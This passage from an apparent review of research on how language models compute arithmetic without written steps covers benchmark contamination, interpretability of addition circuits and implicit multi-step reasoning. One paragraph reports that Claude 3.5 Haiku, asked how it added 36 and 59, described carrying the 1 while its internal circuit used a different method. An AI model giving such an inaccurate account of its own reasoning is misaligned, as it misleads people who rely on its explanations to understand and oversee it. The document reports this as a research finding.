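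The Claude scores are the most reliable, because those models' replies could be prefilled with "Answer:". With the other models, that word could only be added at the end of the question. Gemini 3 Pro's score should be treated with particular caution, since Redwood Research points out that users can't switch off the model's reasoning. Its lead over Opus 4.5 is also smaller than the margin of error, about three percentage points either way for a score near 45%.

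Two of the problems show the level of difficulty. One asks in how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five, and the next has three, which gives 7 × 5 × 3 = 105. The other asks how many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11. There are eight: 121, 242, 363, 484, 616, 737, 858 and 979.

Given each problem five times, Opus 4.5 solved the octopus problem but not the palindrome problem. The octopus problem reduces to a short product, and the formula for counting pairs is well known. The palindrome problem requires either a search or some algebra with the divisibility rule for 11. Two examples prove little, but they show why a problem's difficulty may differ between a person and a model that has to answer immediately.

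Skill at chained arithmetic doesn't fully explain the scores. Qwen3-235B slightly outscored Claude Sonnet 4 on the competition problems but did much worse on nested arithmetic. Qwen3-235B may have learned more standard methods and results, or its training data may have included more of these problems.

Showing the problem five times or adding filler tokens raised Opus 4.5's score by about six points. The prompt's wording did not cause this gain. When Greenblatt told the model to expect filler but included none, it scored 45.8%, almost the same as its normal score, compared with 51.1% with the filler. Counting, rows of dots and meaningless Latin text worked about equally well as filler. The extra tokens may help only with the arithmetic in these problems, but Greenblatt says his results can't settle this.

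### Remembered answers

Opus 4.5 scored 80% to 90%, apparently from memory, on well-known problems from MATH and past papers of two US competitions, the AMC and the AIME. The AIME is open only to pupils who do well in the AMC, and Greenblatt rates a typical AIME problem 8 out of 10 for difficulty. The model scored nearly twice as high on these sets as on his mostly easy problems.

On the more familiar set, Opus 4.5's accuracy was unrelated to difficulty, which the model had rated itself. Poor ratings are unlikely to have hidden a real relation, because the same kind of rating predicted its accuracy on the less familiar set, where it did worse on harder problems.

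Contamination makes a score a poor measure of ability. If a model has memorized the answers to a fraction *m* of the problems and can solve a fraction *s* of the rest, its score is *m* + (1 − *m*)*s*. A model that has memorized 73% of the answers and can solve 45% of the other problems scores about 85%, and so does one that has memorized 83% and can solve only 10% of the others.

Greenblatt suspects that most of the problems in his own set were in the models' training data, though probably without the answers next to them. Only the HMMT problems were definitely too recent to have been included. He reports the check on difficulty only for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4, so other models may have benefited more from memorisation.

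Some direct-answer scores on MATH look more trustworthy. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Qwen2.5-32B did much worse on problems with longer solutions, a drop that would be unlikely if it were mostly reciting memorized answers.

Trustworthy direct-answer scores are missing for the AIME. Most published scores come from tests that allow written steps, even when their labels suggest otherwise. The AIME prompt in *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) includes an explicit instruction to think step by step. *Think²* (2026) has a "standard" prompt separate from its chain-of-thought prompt, but the standard prompt only requires the final line to contain the number, so a model could write a full solution above it. Scores for products in "non-thinking" mode have the same weakness.

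To get a reliable figure, researchers would need an AIME exam written after the model's training data ended and a way to make the model answer immediately.

### Lucky guesses and multiple choice

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a one in 1,000 chance of being right. The exam has two versions a year with 15 problems each, and random guessing on all 30 problems would get an average of 0.03 right.

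A model can guess much better than that. If a problem asks for the remainder after dividing by 11, only 11 answers are possible. A model that could narrow every problem to ten plausible answers and guess among them would get three of the 30 right on average, or 10%. With only 30 problems, each is also worth more than three percentage points, and a score of 50% has a standard error of about nine points. A small difference between two models on a single year's AIME is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

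Guessing matters more in multiple-choice tests. The options also let a model skip most of the calculation. If the choices for 47 × 86 are 3865, 4042, 4137 and 4418, a model can identify 4042 from its last digit alone, by working out 7 × 6.

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, tested Qwen3-14B on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question that covers many subjects besides maths. The model scored 50.4% without reasoning and 76.8% with full reasoning. For the answers without reasoning, they took the option letter to which the model gave the highest probability, so it couldn't fail by writing something irrelevant, as it could with an open question.

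A simple correction for guessing assumes that the model either solves a problem or picks one of the ten options at random. On that assumption, a score of 50.4% means it solved about 45% of the problems and guessed another 5 or 6% correctly. With four options, the same score would mean it solved about 34%. The correction is rough, because a model that can rule out a few options will guess better than chance.

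Scores on yes-or-no questions can be even more misleading. Web of Lies, another task that Mehrafarin and Konstas used, asks whether a person is telling the truth, given a chain of claims about who lies. LLaMA 3.1 8B scored 51% when answering directly, but random guessing would score about 50%. Its 9% on GSM8K is better evidence that it can solve some problems without written steps, because blind guesses rarely succeed there.

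## What happens inside a model when it computes a single sum?

A model that answers 226 − 68 with one token has to find 158 in a single forward pass. Several research groups have traced this computation by changing the network's internal values and seeing how the answer changes. They largely agree on which layers compute the answer and which properties of the numbers matter, but they disagree on how the network combines those properties and whether to call the process an algorithm.

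### Finding the circuit for 226 − 68

Nikankin and colleagues mostly studied Llama 3 8B, which processes "226 − 68 =" as four tokens and has to produce the answer at the equals sign. They report similar results for three other open models: Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B (2023) and GPT-J (2021).

Researchers first looked for the circuit, the small set of connected parts that does the calculation. Using a method called activation patching, they ran the model on 226 − 68 and replaced the values in one part of the network at a time with values from an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17. A part matters if the swap makes the correct answer, 158, less likely or the other problem's answer, 38, more likely.

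The measure averages the relative changes in the two answers' probabilities. Suppose a swap cuts the probability of 158 from 80% to 40% and raises that of 38 from 1% to 3%. The fall counts as (80 − 40)/40 = 1 and the rise as (3 − 1)/1 = 2, so the part scores 1.5.

They tested every attention head and every layer's block of neurons in this way, using 100 problems for each of the four basic operations. The results suggest the following order of events:

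1. Neurons in the first layer process each number and the operator at its own position.
2. A few attention heads copy this information to the equals sign. Each of them copies from one position only.
3. Neurons in the middle and late layers, working at the equals sign, raise the score of the right answer.

Linear probes fit this picture. They could read the answer reliably only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

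To check that they had found enough of the network, the researchers ablated everything outside the circuit and calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

Each term measures how strongly the model favours the right answer, calculated as the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token. A logit is the raw score a token receives before the model converts scores into probabilities. "Empty" means every part is at its average value. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 over the four operations. This is not the share of problems it got right, because the right answer's logit can be close to the highest while another token's is higher.

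About 200 neurons in each of the 16 middle and late layers, or roughly 1.5% of each layer, were enough to keep faithfulness high, for a total of 3,200 neurons per operation. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that operation, so addition and subtraction use partly different circuits.

### How small votes add up to 158

Each neuron has an activation, a number that depends on the problem, and an output vector, which is fixed by training. The block of neurons in a layer multiplies each neuron's output vector by its activation and adds up the results. To understand a neuron, researchers therefore need to know which problems activate it and which answers its output vector makes more likely.

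One neuron in layer 24 is strongly active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and its output raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues call this kind of rule a heuristic. They found several types:

- **Operand range.** The neuron responds when one of the two numbers lies in a certain range.
- **Result range.** It responds when the result lies in a certain range, as in the example above.
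- **Remainder.** It responds when a number leaves a certain remainder after division, for example when the first number is even.

A neuron that responds to only one of the two numbers cannot determine the sum on its own, but it often outputs features that later layers can use.

A few rules together can identify 158, though no single rule can. In the next table, the rule for 150 to 180 comes from the paper, and the other three are made-up examples.

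| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Between 140 and 160 | Even | Ends in 8 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| 156 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| 168 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 148 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 159 | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 |

Small contributions from several neurons can together make one answer far more likely than another, because the odds grow exponentially with the difference between the two answers' logits. If the logit of 158 is 1 higher than that of 168, 158 is only about 2.7 times as likely. If ten neurons each add 0.5 to the logit of 158 and nothing to that of 168, the difference is 5 and 158 is about 148 times as likely.

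### Switching off the rules

Nikankin and colleagues wrote a program to match neurons to rules. For each neuron, it listed the problems on which the neuron did most to promote the right answer, then compared them with the problems a rule should cover. If the overlap exceeded 60%, the neuron counted as an example of the rule. The program found at least one rule for 91% of the 3,200 important neurons.

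In their first ablation test, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, such as "the first number is even", which 226 − 68 fits. They then tested the model on 100 problems that fit the rule and 100 that did not. Accuracy on the problems that fit fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It usually fell less on the others.

The model still got about two-thirds of the matching problems right without the rule. One reason is that neurons often miss some of the problems their rule should cover, so the model was not relying on them on those problems. Another is that the remaining rules still favour the right answer.

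In the second test, the researchers started from a single problem, worked out which rules applied to it, and switched off the neurons that best matched those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons belonging to other rules. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

These tests are good evidence that the neurons help produce the answers, but weaker evidence that the rules describe the neurons correctly. The matching program already took into account how much each neuron promoted the right answer, so removing the best matches was likely to harm performance under many possible labels. The researchers acknowledge that people chose the categories and that the network may divide up the problems differently.

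They also compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of rules does not explain the errors. However, the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker in those problems. The difference was small, and the comparison leaves out support for other answers. The model can also get a problem wrong because an incorrect answer, such as 168, gets too much support.

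The rules appear early in training. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved versions of Pythia from training step 23,000, the first with good arithmetic, to step 143,000. At each stage, the rules that survived to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the contribution from all the rules. They found no sign that the model had first used a different method, although their test could not cover training before step 23,000.

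### Numbers as positions on dials

A rule such as "ends in 8" applies to every tenth number, and hidden states contain similar repeating components, known as Fourier features. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues found that these features were critical for addition in a fine-tuned GPT-2 model. They had only preliminary evidence for larger models that had not been fine-tuned.

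In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for a complete description of how three ordinary models represent numbers. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

They found that nine quantities describe most of what a hidden state contains about a number *a*. These are *a* itself, plus cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for each of the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each sine and cosine pair gives a position on a circle, like the hand of a clock with *T* positions. A point that goes round a circle while moving along a line traces a helix, the shape of a spring, so the researchers call this a helical representation.

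With numbers in this form, a network could add by turning the hands. The table shows this for 36 + 59 = 95.

| Positions on the dial | Hand for 36 | Hand for 59 | Total | Hand for 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 5, a full turn | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 15, a full turn and 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | 95 |

On the dial with ten positions, neighbouring positions are 36 degrees apart. The number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. Their angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, and 180 degrees is position 5.

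This method needs no carrying. The 100-position dial would be enough for any sum below 100, but its positions are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a slight error would give the wrong number. The ten-position dial makes the last digit much easier to read. For larger sums, the quantity for plain size distinguishes 131 from 31. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use dials because dials are more accurate than adding plain sizes, which GPT-J represents too imprecisely.

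To test whether the model uses the helix, they gave GPT-J a problem with a different first number, then replaced that number's hidden state with a reconstruction of the right number's from the nine quantities. This raised the right answer's logit by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real hidden state and 3.1 for a reconstruction from nine powers of the number (*a*, *a*² and so on). The helix reconstruction had 95% of the real hidden state's effect for subtracting 23 but only 66% for multiplying by 1.5, so hidden states probably contain other information that multiplication needs.

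They then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers, numbered from 0 to 27. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 use these helices to build one for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert the sum's helix into an answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark have good evidence for what goes into the middle layers and what comes out, but only a hypothesis about how the neurons combine the helices in between. The obvious method is the identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, but they could not find where the network does these multiplications.

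Periodic patterns also appear in models other than GPT-J. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues compared the vectors that eight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families first use to represent each number. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight. In six models, probes that assumed a wave pattern could usually read a number from its hidden state with more than 80% accuracy, even when the number appeared in ordinary text such as a recipe.

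Štefánik and colleagues also took problems that models got wrong and moved the hidden states towards the wave pattern for the right answer. Depending on the model and layer, this corrected up to 30% of the errors in multiplication and 42% in division. The technique cannot make a model better at arithmetic, because the experimenters had to know the right answer first, but it shows that the pattern influences what the model writes.

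### Rough size and last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Anthropic released this commercial model in October 2024.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons using 30 million "features", each of which tends to respond to one recognisable pattern. They drew a graph of how the features affect each other on a given prompt, then tested the graph by changing features in the real model.

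On 36 + 59, they found two paths that work at the same time:

- **Rough size.** Features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- **Last digit.** Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" lead to a feature for that pair of endings, and then to one for "the sum ends in 5".

The numbers closest to 92 that end in 5 are 85 and 95. Since 95 is nearer, the two paths together give the right answer even though the rough estimate is off by 3. If the estimate were off by more than 5, the answer would be wrong by 10, a common error in Llama 3 8B.

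The last-digit path works like a memorised addition table for single digits, but the model has no step that carries the 1 to the tens column. When the researchers asked it how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same two paths as before, so the model's explanation described the method people learn at school rather than the one it had used.

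The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active where no sum was written. In one case, the model was predicting the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that the model reuses the same addition table in different contexts.

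Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present their successes. Their second network is an imperfect copy, so the graph may leave out other paths that contribute to the answer.

### Separate neurons for separate digits

Baeumel and colleagues describe another arrangement, in which one group of neurons handles the units, another the tens and another the hundreds. They could selectively change the digit at a chosen position in the answer by intervening on these groups. They found the groups in models of different sizes, whether the model processed a number as one token or digit by digit.

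The groups cannot be completely independent if the model adds numbers with carries correctly. In 36 + 59, a tens group that used only the 3 and the 5 would give 8, and the answer would be 85 instead of 95. The tens group must receive some information about the units, or another part of the network must correct its output.

### Do these accounts conflict?

Only the Anthropic researchers analysed 36 + 59 in detail, but the other accounts also imply a way of getting each digit.

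| Account | How the model gets the 9 in 95 | How it gets the 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Rules for ranges favour answers in the nineties | Rules for remainders favour answers that end in 5 |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | The 100-position dial points to about 95 | The ten-position dial points to 5 |
| Lindsey and colleagues | One path estimates that the sum is near 92 | Another path looks up 6 plus 9 |
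| Baeumel and colleagues | A separate group of neurons produces the tens digit | A separate group of neurons produces the units digit |

Much of this is the same finding at different levels of detail. A neuron that responds to results ending in 5 can get that information from the ten-position dial, and one that responds to results in the nineties can get it from the 100-position dial or from plain size. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to the most important neurons in GPT-J rose and fell with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, as they would if the neurons were taking input from the dials. Nikankin and colleagues consider Fourier features only a partial explanation.

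The accounts do differ on whether the network represents the whole sum before it chooses an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark say that the middle layers build a helix representing the sum, which later layers then use. A bag of heuristics doesn't need this stage, because each rule can separately make some answers more likely, in any order.

Both groups may be right about the model they studied most closely. The best evidence for the bag of heuristics comes from Llama 3 8B, while Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the process in GPT-J. They report that the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B. They suggest that Llama's more complicated neurons may be the reason, and that the dials may be only one of several methods that a model combines.

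A path for rough size also differs from a group of neurons for the tens digit. Suppose a model is working out 347 + 231 = 578 and an experimenter replaces the activations of its tens neurons with those from a run on 412 + 323 = 735. If the neurons represent only the tens digit, the answer should change to 538. If they represent the rough size of the sum, the answer should move close to 735 but keep its last digit, giving 738. Baeumel and colleagues were able to change one digit at a time, which suggests that the open models they tested represent digits separately. Claude 3.5 Haiku may work differently, and a sum of two two-digit numbers is a poor test because its tens digit and rough size are nearly the same.

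### Where the calculation happens

A transformer could start calculating at any token. While reading "42 + 20 − 15", for example, it could add 42 and 20 before it reaches the 15. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model uses this ability by removing most of it.

They did this in three stages in Llama 3 8B:

1. For the first 15 layers, no token could use information about the particular numbers elsewhere in the problem. The researchers replaced each token's hidden state with its average over many problems that had the same token in the same place but different numbers elsewhere.
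2. In the next two layers, the last token could collect information from all the others.
3. In the remaining 15 layers, the last token had to finish the calculation alone.

On sums of three numbers, this stripped-down model gave the right answer to 99.5% of the problems that the full model got right. (Mamidanna and colleagues also call this share faithfulness, but unlike Nikankin and colleagues' measure, it counts correct answers.) The two collecting layers have 64 attention heads in total, and accuracy was still 95.5% after the researchers removed 59 of them. Three of the remaining heads each attended mainly to one of the three numbers.

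So for bare sums, nearly all the calculation can happen at the last token, in the second half of the network. This agrees with the probing results, where the answer could be read at the equals sign from layer 16 onward. It also explains why patching experiments find so few important attention heads, since the heads mostly move the numbers to the last token.

The same restrictions worked less well for other operations and models. On two-number problems, Llama 3 8B kept 98.7% of its correct answers for subtraction but only 71.0% for multiplication. GPT-J and Pythia needed seven or eight collecting layers and still kept only about 62% to 65% of their correct sums.

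The wording of the problem made the biggest difference. The table shows results for adding two numbers, A and B, in Llama 3 8B.

| Prompt | Full model's accuracy | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| A + B = | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| The sum of A and B is | 100% | 100% |
| If you add A to B, you will get | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| John has A cookies. Jane has B cookies. Together they have | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| A line of Python code that prints a + b | 99.9% | 0.1% |

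The stripped-down model fails almost completely on the cookie problem, although the full model solves it easily. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that the model needs extra parts of the network to interpret stories and code.

Their averages, however, came from problems with the same wording and different numbers, so they should have preserved the fact that the story calls for addition. The averages removed any information about John's or Jane's number that had reached another word in the early layers. In stories, the numbers may reach the last token indirectly, for example through the word "cookies". The final calculation could then be the same as for a bare sum, and only the route to it would differ. The reuse of the "6 plus 9" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku makes this plausible, but nobody has shown it for the cookie problem.

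### Does one circuit handle every sum?

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that a model may use several methods for a task even when researchers' account of a single method has high faithfulness.

Researchers studied two unrelated tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, addition and remembering which object was in which box. A circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on sums but −0.17 on boxes, which is worse than having no circuit at all. A circuit for boxes scored only 0.12 on sums. Yet a search on a half-and-half mixture of the two tasks found a single circuit that scored 0.92 on sums and 0.70 on boxes. It was mostly a combination of the two separate circuits, and only 2% of its connections were in neither.

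The same thing could happen within arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues' figure of 0.96 covers four operations that share attention heads but use partly different neurons. Even within subtraction, a circuit could contain one method for small numbers and another for large ones, and researchers could not tell this from its faithfulness.

Rai and colleagues looked for such differences by making five versions of the addition task: sums of two numbers, sums of three numbers, and three ways of asking for a sum in words. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on a related version. In three of the five pairs, both circuits worked on each other's problems, while in the other two, only one did.

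Addition therefore looks more uniform than two of the other three tasks in the paper. In the third, continuing a repeated sequence of words, every pair of versions worked in both directions. Of all 136 pairs that Rai and colleagues tested, fewer than a third worked in both directions. In one arithmetic comparison, a circuit from sums of three numbers also handled sums of two, but not the reverse, so the longer sums seem to use everything that the shorter ones do and something more.

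These tests did not include stories or code, on which Mamidanna and colleagues' circuit failed. They also covered only one model. The other two in the paper, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B, got too few of the bare sums right and split most numbers into several tokens.

### Small models and short answers

Most of the detailed evidence comes from models with 6 to 8 billion parameters released between 2021 and 2024. Some of them are poor at arithmetic. Pythia gets nearly a quarter of two-digit sums wrong with Kantamneni and Tegmark's prompt, and over 40% with Mamidanna and colleagues' prompt. A model that can multiply four-digit numbers without written working might have methods that these models lack.

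Some evidence suggests that the findings carry over to larger models. Nikankin and colleagues found that ablation had the same effects in Llama 3 70B, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, combines the answer's size and last digit in the same way. But Štefánik and colleagues tested no model above 30 billion parameters, and none of these studies includes a leading model from 2026.

Nearly all the experiments also use answers that fit into one token. Nikankin and colleagues warn that a model with single-digit tokens might use a different method, because people's methods depend on splitting numbers into digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark similarly note that Gemma 2 9B needs some way to combine separate digits before it can use a dial for the whole number. Baeumel and colleagues' finding of digit groups is the main evidence that covers both kinds of model.

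Longer numbers could bring new problems even for models with three-digit tokens. Štefánik and colleagues tested whether the hidden state at the last token of a long number also contains the earlier tokens. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, a probe could identify the preceding token with 99% accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers of more than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back. To add two 15-digit numbers, such a model would have to collect the parts of each number from several positions, which isn't necessary for 226 − 68 because each number fits in one token.

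### When do many rules amount to an algorithm?

Nikankin and colleagues say that language models use something between a robust algorithm and memorised answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark say that models do learn an algorithm, which they call the Clock. They disagree partly about the facts, such as whether models represent the sum as a helix, and partly about what counts as an algorithm.

A network that combines many simple rules can still use an exact method. Suppose it always computes the last digit of a result correctly and always narrows the result to ten consecutive numbers, such as 151 to 160. If the last digit is 8, the result must be 158. A set of neurons that did both for every problem would implement a correct algorithm for subtraction, even though each neuron followed a simple rule and there was no carrying.

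A network could follow a correct method and still get some answers wrong because its internal values are slightly inaccurate. Nikankin and colleagues contrast Llama's imperfect accuracy with the reliability of a true algorithm, but this doesn't settle whether Llama uses one either. GPT-J, the main example of the Clock, also gets almost one in five two-digit sums wrong.

A more useful difference is how widely a method applies. The instructions for column addition are the same for numbers of any length. A last-digit rule also works at any length, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. Rules about size each cover a limited range. A neuron that recognises results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a sum whose answer is 640, so the network has to learn other neurons for that range from examples. On this view, a model can have a general method for the last digit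 of a sum and a collection of narrower methods for the rest.

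## When a problem has several steps, does the model carry them out in order?

Suppose E = 8, D = E − 5, C = D + 2, B = C + 5 and A = B − 1. A pupil asked for A would work out that D is 3, C is 5, B is 10 and A is 9. A model answering without written working could take the same steps inside the network, each in a later layer than the one before. It could also compute 8 − 5 + 2 + 5 − 1 all at once, or use some other shortcut that never produces the 3, the 5 or the 10.

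The two methods predict different results in experiments.

| Test | If the model works in order | If the model uses a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Read the hidden states | D, C and B appear one after another, in later and later layers | The answer can appear without them |
| Replace an intermediate value | The answer changes to match | The answer stays the same |
| Reword or reorder the problem | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls if the new version doesn't suit the shortcut |
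| Add more steps | Accuracy holds until the layers run out | Accuracy falls on lengths that were rare in training |

### A chain that a shortcut can solve

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch on chains of one to five additions and subtractions. They replaced each result with its remainder after division by 23, so that every number fitted in one token.

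In one of their examples, a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3 and c = 4 + b. Working in order gives a = 8, b = 5 and c = 9. The shortcut is to add the numbers with the signs printed in front of them, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, which also gives 9. With the shortcut, the order of the equations doesn't matter and the model doesn't need to calculate b.

If the second equation is changed to b = 3 − a, working in order gives b = −5 and c = −1 (or 22, as a remainder). Adding the numbers with their printed signs gives 6 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 15, which is wrong because the minus sign in front of a changes the signs of the 6 and the 2. The correct sum is 3 − 6 − 2 + 4. Lin and colleagues call this weakness the "Variable as Subtrahend Plight" (a subtrahend is the quantity being subtracted).

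A model could still use a cleverer shortcut, counting how many times each number changes sign and then adding all the signed numbers in parallel. For example, if the third equation is also reversed, to c = 4 − b, the 6 and the 2 change sign twice and become positive again. Correct answers to such problems therefore don't prove that a model works in order, but wrong answers are good evidence that it is neither working in order nor using this shortcut.

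### The same model, trained on two kinds of data

Lin and colleagues first trained the model on chains whose equations always came in the order of the calculation. They excluded from the test any chain that began with the same two steps as a training chain, even with different letters, so the model couldn't recall an intermediate result. It solved 100% of the test chains at the lengths it had trained on, 99% with one extra step and nearly 90% with two.

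They then used activation patching to find out how. In the chain a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + d, the value of d is 15, and it is still 15 if the first two equations become a = 4 + 1 and d = a + 10. Hidden states copied from the altered chain affected the answer before the model had finished computing d but had little effect afterwards, as expected if the model passes on the value of d. When the researchers changed the numbers so that d was different, the effect continued into the later steps.

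The important hidden states were at the end of each equation, in deeper layers for each successive equation. When the researchers limited each token to information from the last six tokens, the length of one equation, accuracy collapsed. It recovered quickly once tokens could also use the previous equation. Together, these tests are strong evidence that this model carries out the steps in order.

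The second model, trained on chains with shuffled equations, did much worse. The table shows its accuracy by the number of equations that subtract a letter. The ranges cover three ways of ordering the equations. A random guess would be right about 4% of the time.

| Equations that subtract a letter | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 90–92% |
| 1 | 73–83% | 15–33% | 9–20% |
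| 2 | 15–35% | 8% | 3–4% |
| 3 | – | 8–12% | 2–5% |
| 4 | – | – | 2–3% |

A model that worked in order would solve 3 − a about as accurately as a − 3. The first model did, and its accuracy on seven-step chains varied only slightly with the number of subtracted letters. The second model solved five-step chains almost perfectly, but only when the shortcut worked.

The first model had an easier task, though. Each letter it needed was the result of the previous equation, so it never had to search for one. Lin and colleagues regard this as a kind of shortcut too, because the model learned to work in order only for a fixed layout.

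### Do large models use the same shortcut?

Ordinary language models see equations in many different orders during training, so Lin and colleagues expected them to resemble the second model. They gave three-step chains to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, all released in 2024, and asked for only the answer. They kept every intermediate result between 0 and 22 so the models didn't have to deal with negative numbers or remainders.

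All four models did much worse on chains that subtracted letters. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted letters to about 30% with two. It did better than that even on nine-step chains that subtracted no letters and gave the equations in order, so the number of steps was evidently not the main difficulty.

The researchers found the same pattern when they rewrote the equations as sentences about people's apples.

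| Model | Order of the sentences | No letter subtracted | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | In order | 94% | 47% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | Reversed | 93% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | Shuffled | 88% | 39% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | In order | 98% | 79% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Reversed | 91% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Shuffled | 85% | 64% | 20% |

Lin and colleagues say that the order of the sentences mattered much less than whether letters were subtracted, as we would expect if the models were just collecting numbers. Most of the table fits this, but Claude's accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 35% to 5% when the sentences were reversed. With about 100 problems in each test, a drop that large is unlikely to be chance. Collecting numbers can't explain it, so Claude may have solved some of the problems by another method that depends on the order.

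### Looking for the intermediate results

In *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, Yu (2024) used probes to look for the intermediate values directly. The chain at the start of this section is one of Yu's examples. Yu generated 2,000 problems for each test and trained a probe on every layer to read each value from the last token of the prompt.

One of the two models was Qwen2.5-72B, which Yu told to answer directly. The other was a version of Mistral 7B that other researchers had trained by gradually removing the written steps from its training examples, a method called implicit chain of thought.

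The probes found the first value and the final answer in Qwen's later layers, but when a problem had more than one value in between, they found hardly any trace of those values. In Mistral, each value became readable just after the one before it. The second value appeared at about layer 20 of 32 in three-step problems and layer 23 in four-step problems. In five-step problems, the model got to its last layer before it reached the fourth and fifth values.

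Yu concludes that Mistral works in order and that Qwen probably relies on experience to guess the answer. But each step in Yu's chains adds a number to the previous letter or subtracts a number from it, and never subtracts the letter itself. The numbers can therefore always be combined directly, without the intermediate values. The result doesn't show what Qwen would do on a problem that requires those values.

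Yu also probed only the last token. If Qwen stored its intermediate results at the end of each equation, as Lin and colleagues' first model did, Yu's probes would have missed them.

Yu then reversed the order of the equations or divided every number by 10. Neither change would make the problems much harder for a person.

| Model | Steps | Original | Reversed | Divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
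| Qwen2.5-72B, told to answer directly | 3 | 99.8% | 89.0% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, told to answer directly | 4 | 83.2% | 41.9% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, told to answer directly | 5 | 65.2% | 14.9% | 59.1% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to leave out steps | 3 | 78.2% | 13.7% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to leave out steps | 4 | 31.9% | 4.7% | 15.2% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to leave out steps | 5 | 4.8% | 1.8% | 5.4% |

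The simple predictions were wrong for both models. Mistral did far worse than Qwen on three-step problems, although it works in order and so should have coped with the changes. When Yu reversed the equations, the probes could find only the starting value in Mistral, so the ordered method had failed completely. Qwen fell from 65.2% to 14.9%, which suggests that it wasn't just collecting the numbers, since that would give the same total in any order.

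Reversed equations are harder for a transformer than for a person, because each token receives information only from earlier tokens. When "A = B − 1" comes first, the model can't compute A yet because the value of B depends on later equations. It has to keep all the equations available until it reaches "E = 8" and then do the whole calculation in the few tokens that remain. A drop in accuracy on reversed problems is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a shortcut.

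### When is the answer settled?

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) asked in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* whether a model has already found the answer to a multi-step problem before it starts writing a chain of thought. They concluded that it finds the intermediate and final answers only as it writes.

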